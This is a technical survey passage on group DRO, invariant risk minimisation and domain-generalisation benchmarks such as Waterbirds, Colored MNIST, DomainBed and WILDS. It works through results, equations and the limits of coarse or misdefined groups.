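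$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor should be the same in training and in use. A spurious correlation distorts the second. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so for a model that ignores the bird, seeing water multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. The test set splits backgrounds evenly within each class, so seeing water there should leave the odds unchanged. The second factor also changes under attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare. Class imbalance distorts the third factor, $P(y)$. The remaining type is attribute generalisation, where the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

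Yang and colleagues found that existing methods improve worst-group accuracy for some of these types but not others. They classify Waterbirds and CelebA as having spurious correlations, but MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance. A large gain on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on a dataset whose problem is a rare attribute. The classification of MultiNLI agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' description of its shortcut as mild, and it makes the different ranking of methods on that dataset less surprising.

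### When the minority groups have eight images

Apart from Waterbirds, the benchmarks also contain many minority examples. Delzer and Bender compared methods under conditions closer to those of a small medical study. For each of four of their five datasets, they used 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each minority group. The tasks included detecting tumours in tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. The fifth dataset, photographs of ovarian follicles, was already small and had a natural shortcut, follicle size.

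The researchers first trained networks from scratch with ERM, which gave worst-group test accuracies from 1.0% to 48.1%, and then applied each method to these same biased networks. They report that the three methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining.

Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender didn't hold out any examples for it, so on the four constructed datasets it had to reuse 32 training images, eight from each group. They acknowledge this probably made it less effective. The networks also weren't pretrained, and one seemed to ignore the true feature entirely on a simple synthetic dataset. If so, a new last layer might have little to use. Group DRO could change every layer and use all 800 images.

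Group DRO was also tested under unusual conditions, because it was used to correct an already trained network instead of to train one. Both methods also had very little validation data for model selection. With two validation images in a minority group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and changing one of those two predictions moves the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

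The most consistently effective method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It uses a generative model to alter each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If changing a slide's colour reverses a tumour detector's prediction, the teacher keeps the original label, and the altered image joins the training data. This creates new minority examples, which neither group DRO nor last-layer retraining can do.

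The method needs no group labels, but it needs a reliable teacher to judge the altered images. In the experiments, the teacher was a second classifier trained on a version of the data without the shortcut, so the method had information that group DRO lacked. A developer without such a classifier would need an expert to judge the images instead. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000.

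## Do these methods help on domains absent from training?

Group DRO and adversarial removal seldom beat carefully tuned ERM on domains absent from training. Of the ten real datasets in *WILDS*, group DRO improved on ERM only on the one where the test data contain no new domains.

Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of the training groups. If the groups are hospitals, it covers a test set that combines data from those hospitals in any proportions, but not data from a new hospital that differs from all of them.

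### A test domain outside the mixtures

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Colored MNIST, a dataset that makes this limit easy to calculate. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain (A), 90% in the other (B), and 10% in the test domain.

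| Classifier | Domain A | Domain B | Any mixture of A and B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the colour | 80% | 90% | 80% to 90% | 10% |
| Uses only the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With A and B as its groups, group DRO selects the colour classifier over the digit classifier, because their worst error rates are 20% and 25% respectively. Training with cross-entropy leads to the same choice. Group DRO fits domain A, where the colour gives odds of 4 to 1 on the class and the digit gives only 3 to 1.

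Colour and class disagree in 20% of examples in training domain A, 10% in training domain B and 90% in the test domain. A weighted mixture of A and B matches the test domain only if the weight $q$ on A satisfies $0.2q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.9$, which gives $q = 8$ and a weight of −7 on B. Group DRO's uncertainty set allows only weights between 0 and 1, so it excludes the test domain.

Someone who knew that colour was the shortcut could instead define four groups by class and colour. The test domain is a mixture of those four groups, so group DRO's guarantee would cover it. The colour classifier would score 0% in two of the groups, and the digit classifier would score 75% in all four.

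### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues use domain labels differently. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best one in every training domain. Write $\Phi$ for the representation, $w$ for the classifier and $R^e$ for the expected loss in domain $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

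On Colored MNIST, a representation of the colour does not meet this condition, because the best classifier gives the matching class a probability of 80% in domain A and 90% in domain B. A representation of the digit meets it, because that probability is 75% in both domains.

Adversarial removal requires the representation to have the same distribution in every domain, so it can lose useful features when a class is more common in some domains than in others. IRM can keep those features as long as they predict the class equally well in every domain.

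The exact condition is hard to enforce, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction directly, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient is zero when making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that domain. A colour classifier that is 85% confident is overconfident in A and underconfident in B, so it incurs a penalty in both.

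IRM was 66.9% accurate on the test domain and ERM was 17.1% accurate. A third network was trained with ERM on grey images, so it could not use colour, and it reached 73.0%.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation can miss the invariance it is meant to find, even on very simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM on new domains. They also found it extremely sensitive to the particular data sample.

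The main theoretical objection is that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail when there are too few training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with two kinds of Gaussian features. Invariant features have the same relation to the class in every domain, while the relation of environmental features to the class varies. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure is due to the objective. If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM's best solution is the ideal predictor only when there are more training domains than environmental features.

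With too few training domains, IRM can keep a combination of environmental features that fails in a new domain. Suppose there are two environmental features with equal variance. For one class they average 3 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 3 in the second, and for the other class the averages are the same but negative. Neither feature has a stable relation to the class, but their sum averages 4 for one class and −4 for the other in both domains. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition, and IRM keeps it because it lowers the training loss. In a new domain where the signs are reversed, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training domain would usually expose the problem, but photographs presumably have far more varying features than any dataset has domains.

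For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can incur almost no IRM penalty and still fail on a new domain. Their example matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, but matches ERM's predictor on nearly all data from a domain far enough from the training ones. The share of training data on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, and with 1,000 features that share could be less than one example in a trillion. The proof shows that IRM's objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find one.

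### DomainBed

Papers on domain generalisation had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, therefore ran nine methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets, in a test suite called DomainBed. The datasets are:

- Colored MNIST
- Rotated MNIST, with digits at six angles
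- PACS, with photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches
- VLCS, with photographs from four older datasets
- Office-Home, with household objects in four styles
- Terra Incognita, with wildlife photographs from cameras in different places
- DomainNet, a larger collection of objects in several styles

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods including ERM, group DRO, IRM and domain-adversarial training, which uses an adversary to remove information about the domain from the learned features. They held out each domain in turn and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

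Model selection is difficult here because there are normally no validation data from the test domain. They compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of each training domain, pools these examples, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains with each of the training domains hidden in turn, picks the setting with the highest average accuracy on the hidden ones, and then retrains on all of them.
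- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled examples from the test domain. It requires data that a developer would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

The table gives average accuracy on hidden domains over the seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
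| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

(These figures come from the first version of the paper, from July 2020. Those in the version published in 2021 differ slightly.)

None of the nine methods beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule. ERM also outperformed the best earlier published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They accept that some competing methods might overtake ERM with similar improvements.

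Most of group DRO's deficit relative to ERM under training-domain validation comes from DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, group DRO averaged 70.9% and ERM 71.3%. It might be fairer to say that group DRO made little difference on those six and hurt accuracy considerably on DomainNet. Perhaps it kept adding weight to a training domain that was simply hard.

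### Real shifts in *WILDS*

Koh and colleagues ran a similar comparison of group DRO, IRM and CORAL on datasets where the domains arise naturally. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. It has the same aim as domain-adversarial training but does not use an adversary. Each dataset has its own performance measure, and higher is better in every row.

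| Dataset | What is new at test time | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides | Hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | Experimental batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | Molecular structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat photographs | Places and times | 51.2 | not run | not run | 47.9 |
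| Online comments (CivilComments) | Nothing | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Satellite images, land use | Years | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Satellite images, wealth | Countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | Reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Computer code | Repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Group DRO beat ERM by 14 points on CivilComments but did worse than ERM on the other nine datasets. CORAL also improved on ERM on CivilComments, and by 1.8 points on the wildlife photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute the CivilComments gains from CORAL and IRM to their implementation, which drew extra examples from the minority groups, so using the labels for domain alignment itself produced almost no benefit.

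Some of group DRO's deficits relative to ERM are within the noise. On the tumour slides, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs, so group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points means little. But on the cell images, the deficit was 6.9 points and ERM's standard deviation was only 0.4.

### Could any method do better than ERM?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, prove that in one setting no method can improve on ERM without further assumptions. They treat domain generalisation as a repeated game. In round $t$, the learner picks parameters $\hat\beta_t$, and an adversary then picks a domain with expected loss $f_t$. The learner can use that domain for training in all later rounds. After $T$ rounds, its regret is

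$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\hat\beta_t)\;-\;\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta),$$

the extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight. ERM in this game means minimising the total loss over all the domains seen so far.

In interpolation, the adversary can choose only mixtures of a fixed set of domains. ERM's regret over $T$ rounds then grows like $\log T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. No method can guarantee slower growth in regret.

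In extrapolation, the adversary can use weights that still add up to 1 but go as low as $-\alpha$. For two domains and a single round, the worst case is

$$R_{\max}+\alpha\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of the two domain losses. A model now pays for doing better in one domain than in the other. Counting errors on Colored MNIST, the colour classifier's worst case is $0.2 + 0.1\alpha$, while the digit classifier's stays at 0.25. The digit classifier is therefore better once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. At $\alpha = 7$, the colour classifier's error is 90%, exactly as in the real test domain.

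Extrapolation is much harder over many rounds. No method can guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero if the adversary can respond to each of the learner's choices. When the adversary must fix its choices in advance, the best rate any method can guarantee is regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. ERM with added random noise achieves this rate, but only with a procedure for solving difficult optimisation problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that any method with shrinking average regret has to solve an NP-hard problem.

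The proofs assume that the loss in each domain is strongly convex, which rules out neural networks, and that the learner observes each domain's exact expected loss. "Optimal" refers to how fast regret grows over a long series of domains, with retraining after each, so ERM may not have the lowest loss on the next domain. The result therefore offers little reassurance to someone deploying a model once, at one new hospital. On Colored MNIST, for example, ERM's colour-based model would be wrong 90% of the time when it first met the test domain. After retraining with that domain included, ERM would learn to use the digit instead, because the colour would match the class in only 60% of images on average.

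### Objections to the benchmarks

Koh and colleagues point out that DomainBed's datasets have few domains, which can differ greatly, and suggest that future methods could use the larger number in *WILDS*. But more domains have not been enough for existing methods. Group DRO performed worse than ERM on both the wildlife dataset, which has 323 cameras, and the molecule dataset, which has 120,084 structures. Koh and colleagues also note that group DRO was designed for changes in the proportions of known groups, and CORAL for cases where unlabelled test data are available.

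The rule for choosing hyperparameters can change which method ranks first. In DomainBed, IRM leads ERM by 0.3 points under test-domain validation, entirely because of Colored MNIST, where IRM scores 70.2% and ERM scores 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM is 1.8 points behind. Under training-domain validation, IRM's score on Colored MNIST drops to 51.8%, about the same as ERM's 52.0%, presumably because a model that uses colour does well on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters.

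The best rule also differs between the two benchmarks. In DomainBed, validation data from the training domains gave better results than holding out one of those domains for validation, while in *WILDS*, validation data from separate, unseen domains worked as well or better. The number of domains may explain this, since holding out one PACS domain for testing and another for validation leaves only two for training.

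Group DRO isn't designed to maximise average accuracy, so its accuracy on the hardest unseen domain also matters. On PACS, at least, ERM does better by that measure too. In the published DomainBed results, which *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reproduces, sketches were the hardest unseen domain for ERM, group DRO, IRM and domain-adversarial training. ERM scored 79.3% on them, compared with 78.3% for group DRO, 76.1% for IRM and 73.5% for domain-adversarial training.

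A more serious objection is that domain labels may not correspond to the cause of the failure, as when Colored MNIST is divided into A and B instead of by colour. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a random split produces domains with no useful differences, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new shortcuts and destroy the stable relation that IRM needs.

Sometimes no reweighting of the groups would help. Koh and colleagues examined a dataset of New York police stops that they left out of *WILDS*. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not improve it. They suggest that the data for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

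### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not clearly changed this conclusion. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites DomainBed's result as the reason for running a new benchmark. Papers on newer methods report beating ERM, usually by small margins. The method in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025), which adjusts the gradients early in training, improved on the best previous results by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on Terra Incognita.

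Margins of this size are hard to interpret because baseline scores change when the methods are rerun. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 49.0% for a rerun of ERM on Terra Incognita, compared with the 46.1% that papers usually quote. Its rerun of IB-ERM, a 2021 variant of ERM, scored 50.3% instead of the 56.4% originally reported. IB-ERM's lead over ERM therefore shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3.

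Training ERM better can matter more than changing its objective. According to *What's in a Latent?* (2025), a training recipe called ERM++ raises ERM's accuracy by 4.2 points on PACS and 3.7 on Terra Incognita. The paper's own method, GUIDE, finds structure in the features of an image-generating model and uses no domain labels. It averaged 66.3% over five DomainBed datasets, 2.2 points more than DA-ERM, an earlier method that also adapts its classifier to the domain. If that result holds, the domain labels supplied with these datasets may not be the most useful way to divide them.

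Large pretrained models have changed the scores of these methods more than their ranking. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests classifiers on features from the CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 families of image models. Its method gives the classifier information about the domain, such as the description "a pencil sketch", rather than removing it. The method beat ERM on pooled data in most configurations, but the gain was marginal or absent for the largest models. Its best average on PACS was 98.6%, compared with 85.7% for ERM in DomainBed, which leaves little room to distinguish between methods. These models were probably pretrained on many paintings, cartoons and sketches, so PACS may no longer test performance on unseen domains.

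## What happens when groups are coarse or follow the wrong attribute?

Group DRO helps far less when the groups are too coarse or follow an attribute other than the shortcut, and sometimes it does no better than ERM. Such groups mix examples where the shortcut works with examples where it fails, and group DRO can only weight each group as a whole. This problem can occur even if every group label is correct.

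### Group weights leave the inside of a group unchanged

Suppose a group $G$ has $n_G$ training examples and contains a smaller subgroup $h$ with $n_h$ examples. If group DRO gives $G$ the weight $q_G$, the subgroup's share of the group's total weight is

$$\frac{q_G \cdot n_h/n_G}{q_G} = \frac{n_h}{n_G}$$

The weight cancels, so no choice of group weights can change the proportions inside a group.

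If the groups in Waterbirds are just the two classes, 95% of the birds in each group are on their usual background, and reweighting the groups doesn't change that share. The background-only classifier is wrong on 5% of each group and the hypothetical classifier that uses the bird is wrong on 7%, so group DRO selects the background-only classifier, as ERM does.

Dividing the images by background works somewhat better. Landbirds make up 98.4% of the land group and waterbirds make up 85.2% of the water group, so the background alone still predicts the class with 85.2% to 98.4% accuracy, however the groups are weighted. But the background-only classifier has a worst-group error of 14.8%, on the water group, while the bird classifier's is 7%. Group DRO would therefore choose the bird classifier, though not if its error were above 14.8%. It would also favour a model that combines the two cues,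 because a bird on land is still 62 times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird.

A coarse group also gives only a weak guarantee about its subgroups. Its loss is the weighted average of theirs, and losses are never negative, so

$$L_h \le \frac{n_G}{n_h}\,L_G$$

Only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on land, so the error rate on that subgroup can be up to about 20 times the error rate on waterbirds as a whole. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still have an error rate of only about 5% on waterbirds.

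### Groups designed to conflict

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, tested group DRO on groups that mix several combinations of class and attribute. They call a grouping imperfect if no mixture of its groups reproduces data in which all the combinations are equally common. They used three datasets:

- **CelebA.** The first group has 65,487 dark-haired men, 22,880 dark-haired women and 22,880 blond women. The second has 1,387 dark-haired men, 48,749 dark-haired women and all 1,387 blond men. Every man in the first group has dark hair, and so does every woman in the second.
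- **MultiNLI.** One group has all the sentence pairs without a negation word. The second has contradictions containing "nobody" or "nothing" and other pairs containing "no" or "never". The third has the reverse. Raising the weight of either the second or the third group therefore strengthens the link between one pair of words and contradiction.
- **Tweets.** The task is to class about 100,000 tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. An automatic classifier had assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English, and these four varieties are the groups.

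The tweet grouping is the most realistic, since a developer might well have dialect labels and use them directly as groups. By the published counts, 59.5% of tweets in the African American English group are labelled abusive, compared with 17.7% in the white-aligned group. Group weights can't change either percentage, so dialect remains a useful cue for the model.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy, always measured on the clean groups, which separate every combination of class and attribute. Group-conditional DRO is Zhou and colleagues' own method.

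| Method | Training groups | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Group resampling | Clean | 86.8% | 67.0% | 55.4% |
| Group resampling | Imperfect | 44.2% | 67.3% | 26.1% |
| Group DRO | Clean | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO | Imperfect | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO | Clean | 88.8% | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| Group-conditional DRO | Imperfect | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

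With imperfect groups, group DRO scored within three points of ERM on all three datasets. On CelebA, it scored 43 points lower than it did with clean groups. Zhou and colleagues selected every model by its performance on the worst clean group in the validation data, so group DRO failed even though model selection used the right groups.

The within-group limit explains much of the CelebA result. Raising the weight of the 1,387 blond men also raises the weight of the 48,749 dark-haired women in the same group, about 35 for each blond man. Even if that group had all the weight, blond men would account for only 2.7% of it.

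However, the limit doesn't explain everything. The same counts imply that giving the second group 69% of the weight would make 8.3% of the men and 8.3% of the women blond, so gender would no longer predict hair colour. Some weights would therefore remove the shortcut, although they wouldn't make all four combinations equally common. Group DRO may have missed them because it chooses weights that raise the loss, not weights that make the attribute uninformative. Even with the weights that remove the shortcut, blond people would be rare, so a model could still do badly on them.

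### Reweighting examples within groups

Group-conditional DRO addresses the limit directly by giving each example a weight within its group as well as a weight for the group. Write $N$ for the size of the training set, $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $p(g)$ for its share of the training set. The weights must satisfy

$$q(g)\le\frac{p(g)}{\alpha},\qquad \frac{1}{N}\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta n_g}$$

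where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants between 0 and 1. The first condition caps the weight of each group. The second caps the weight of each example at $1/\beta$ times its ordinary weight within the group, and sets a minimum so that no example drops out.

In practice, the algorithm sorts each group's examples by loss. The examples with the highest losses have their weight multiplied by $1/\beta$, and the rest have theirs multiplied by $n_g/N$. Since the weights must add up to 1, the share of examples that can have the high weight is

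$$\frac{\beta(N-n_g)}{N-\beta n_g}$$

This share is smaller for larger groups, where the exceptions to a shortcut should be a smaller fraction of the data.

Zhou and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$ for the imperfect CelebA groups. In the second group, this multiplies the weights of the 3,600 or so photographs with the highest losses (about 7.1% of the group) by 10, and the other weights by 0.32. If all 1,387 blond men are among them, their share of the group's weight rises from 2.7% to 26.9%. The algorithm updates the group weights at every step, but it updates the example weights only once per pass through the data or when worst-group validation accuracy falls, because sorting a large dataset is slow.

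The method recovered most of the accuracy that group DRO had lost on CelebA and MultiNLI, and about three fifths of it on the tweets. It also helped when an algorithm grouped the tweets into eight clusters of similar meaning. With those clusters, its worst-group accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 32.8% for group DRO and 34.3% for ERM.

With the imperfect groups, average accuracy was lower than group DRO's, at 89.3% compared with 95.8% on CelebA and 72.0% compared with 79.6% on the tweets. The tweet results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points across runs. Weighting individual examples by their loss brings back a problem that predefined groups were meant to solve, because a high loss may mean that an example is mislabelled. The groups still limit this problem, since a group's total weight doesn't depend on the weights inside it.

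The developer also has to judge how good the grouping is. Zhou and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ for clean groups and values between 0.1 and 0.25 for imperfect ones. On MultiNLI with clean groups, higher values tended to work better because they make the method more like ordinary group DRO.

### Grouping by the attribute where the gap appears

Alloula, Jones and colleagues argue in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) that sex can be the wrong attribute for defining groups, even when a model does worse for women than for men. Their starting point was a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Resampling the data by sex didn't close the gap, and neither did altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes. Olesen, Weng and colleagues later found in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, and that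 these were more common in one sex than the other. Once the test data were balanced for these artefacts, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

Alloula and colleagues reproduced this pattern in four datasets, each with a class $Y$, a shortcut attribute $A$ and a second attribute $S$, all with two values.

| Dataset | Class $Y$ | Shortcut attribute $A$ | Second attribute $S$ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
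| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Background colour | Colour of the digit | 60,000 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, $A$ matches $Y$ in 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$. A model that relies on $A$ can therefore score up to 15 points higher on examples with $S=0$, although $S$ isn't the cause of the gap. In the test data, all eight combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$ are equally common, so $A$ doesn't help predict $Y$.

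They tested four methods. Group DRO and group resampling reweight the data, while the other two change the model. The adversarial method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues trains for independence within each class, and the fourth method gives a shared network a separate final classifier for each group. These last two methods need both classes in every group, so their groupings leave out $Y$.

Alloula and colleagues used 15 groupings for the reweighting methods and 12 for the others, including noisy and random versions. They give the total as 306 models, but the groupings, methods, datasets and three repetitions they list would require 648.

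They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Some groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07 over ERM, and others lowered it. The largest drop was 0.14, for the adversarial method when grouping by $S$ on MNIST. For the reweighting methods, the useful groupings were those with both $A$ and $Y$.

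The next table shows, for each choice of groups, the accuracy on the worse-served $S$ group and the gap between the two $S$ groups, averaged over group DRO, resampling and the four datasets.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse $S$ group | Gap between the $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| $S$ | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| $S \times Y$ | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| $A$ | 0.696 | 0.074 |
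| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| $A \times Y$ | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $Y \times S \times A$ | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by $A \times Y$ helped the worse-served $S$ group far more than grouping by $S$ itself. This follows from the within-group limit. $A$ matches $Y$ in at least 80% of the examples whatever weights the two $S$ groups have, so the model can keep using the shortcut.

The evidence that grouping by $S$ does harm is weaker. Grouping by $S$ gave an accuracy of 0.694, which is only 0.011 below ERM's, with standard deviations of over 0.02 for both, and almost the same as for random groups. Alloula and colleagues count 10 of 16 experiments in which grouping by $S$ hurt performance and describe the "remaining 4" as showing no effect, which leaves two unexplained. They also tuned the learning rate, L2 penalty and batch size for ERM and used the same settings for every method. The penalty was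 only 0.0001, the default setting at which Sagawa and colleagues saw no benefit from group DRO on CelebA. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from poor tuning rather than the choice of groups.

The average gap for ERM also depends heavily on MNIST. On the balanced test data, the two $S$ groups differed by 19.4 points on MNIST and 5.2 on CheXpert, but by less than a point on CelebA and CivilComments.

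### Measuring how much a grouping can correct

To explain these results, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test data. They treated the data as eight proportions $p_1,\dots,p_8$, one for each combination of $Y$, $S$ and $A$, and measured the distance with a KL divergence. The values they report match

$$D=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

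which is zero when all eight combinations are equally common. The table shows the proportions before and after balancing. Each row covers two combinations, one for each class, and gives the share of each.

| Combination | Training data | $A \times Y$ balanced | All eight balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S=0$, $A$ matches $Y$ | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| $S=0$, $A$ doesn't match $Y$ | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
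| $S=1$, $A$ matches $Y$ | 20.0% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| $S=1$, $A$ doesn't match $Y$ | 5.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Divergence $D$ | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

(The paper prints the divergence in the opposite direction, from the training data to the balanced data. That would give 0.344, 0.098 and 0, so the ranking is the same.)

Balancing by $Y$, $S$, $A$ or $S \times Y$ leaves the divergence at 0.527 because the groups in each case are already the same size, so resampling them equally changes nothing. Alloula and colleagues also searched for the best possible weights, as a guide to what group DRO might achieve, and found none that improved on 0.527 for these groupings.

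Balancing by $A \times Y$ removes most but not all of the divergence. The examples where $A$ doesn't match $Y$ come mostly from $S=1$, and weighting an $A \times Y$ group can't change that. After balancing, $A$ matches $Y$ in 73% of the examples with $S=0$ and 36% of those with $S=1$, so a model that has access to $S$ can still partly use $A$ to predict $Y$. Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining divergence to a new correlation between $S$ and $Y$, but the two classes are still equally common in both $S$ groups.

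The lower the divergence, the better the models did on the test data, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. This supports the explanation, although the groupings fall mostly into two clusters, those that separate the exceptions to the shortcut and those that don't. A developer usually couldn't do this calculation, because it requires knowing the shortcut, the second attribute and the proportions in the test data.

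### Noisy labels and finer groups

Alloula and colleagues also gave between 1% and 50% of the examples the wrong $A \times Y$ group label, without changing the class labels. Group DRO and resampling performed worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still outperformed ERM at every error rate. With half the group labels wrong, accuracy in the worse $S$ group was still 0.741, compared with 0.694 when using correct labels of $S$, the wrong attribute.

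The two methods that change the model were less dependable. Both often performed worse than ERM at every noise level, and the network with a separate classifier for each group was sensitive to even a little noise.

Making the groups finer did little harm. Alloula and colleagues randomly split each $A \times Y$ or $S \times Y$ group in two, and performance changed little. A random split leaves the proportions in each half about the same, so it neither adds nor removes useful mixtures. On CivilComments, they split mentions of gender into male and other genders, and mentions of religion into Christianity and other religions. Neither change had a significant effect. They suggest that someone unsure which attribute matters could safely use more groups.

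That advice has limits in small datasets. In Alloula and colleagues' CheXpert training data, each of the rarest combinations should make up 1.25% of the images, or about 40 if all 3,225 were available for training. Small groups are a particular problem for model selection. When the researchers trained *Just Train Twice* on CheXpert and selected the model using $A \times Y$ groups, its AUC was 0.791, compared with 0.740 for ERM. When they used all eight $Y \times S \times A$ groups instead, the AUC was only 0.682, perhaps because the validation set had so few examples of the rarest combinations.

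### Hidden subclasses and several shortcuts

A class or attribute can contain unlabelled subclasses. In *Coarse Race Data Conceals Disparities in Clinical Risk Score Performance* (2023), Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues found that a clinical risk score's performance often varied more within four broad ethnic groups than between them. Training on the four groups could therefore miss the patients for whom the score works worst.

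Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that a model trained on a broad disease label can have high overall accuracy yet fail on a rare, dangerous subtype. The patient groups that matter can also change, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic with new variants, vaccination, earlier infections and new treatments. Groups chosen early in the pandemic might therefore have missed the patients at greatest risk later.

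One response is to look for the subclasses automatically. GEORGE, a method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues proposed in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the examples within each labelled class, then runs group DRO on the clusters. This overcomes the within-group limit only if the clusters separate the model's failures from its successes. The tweet clusters in Zhou and colleagues' experiment evidently did not, since group DRO with those clusters did no better than ERM.

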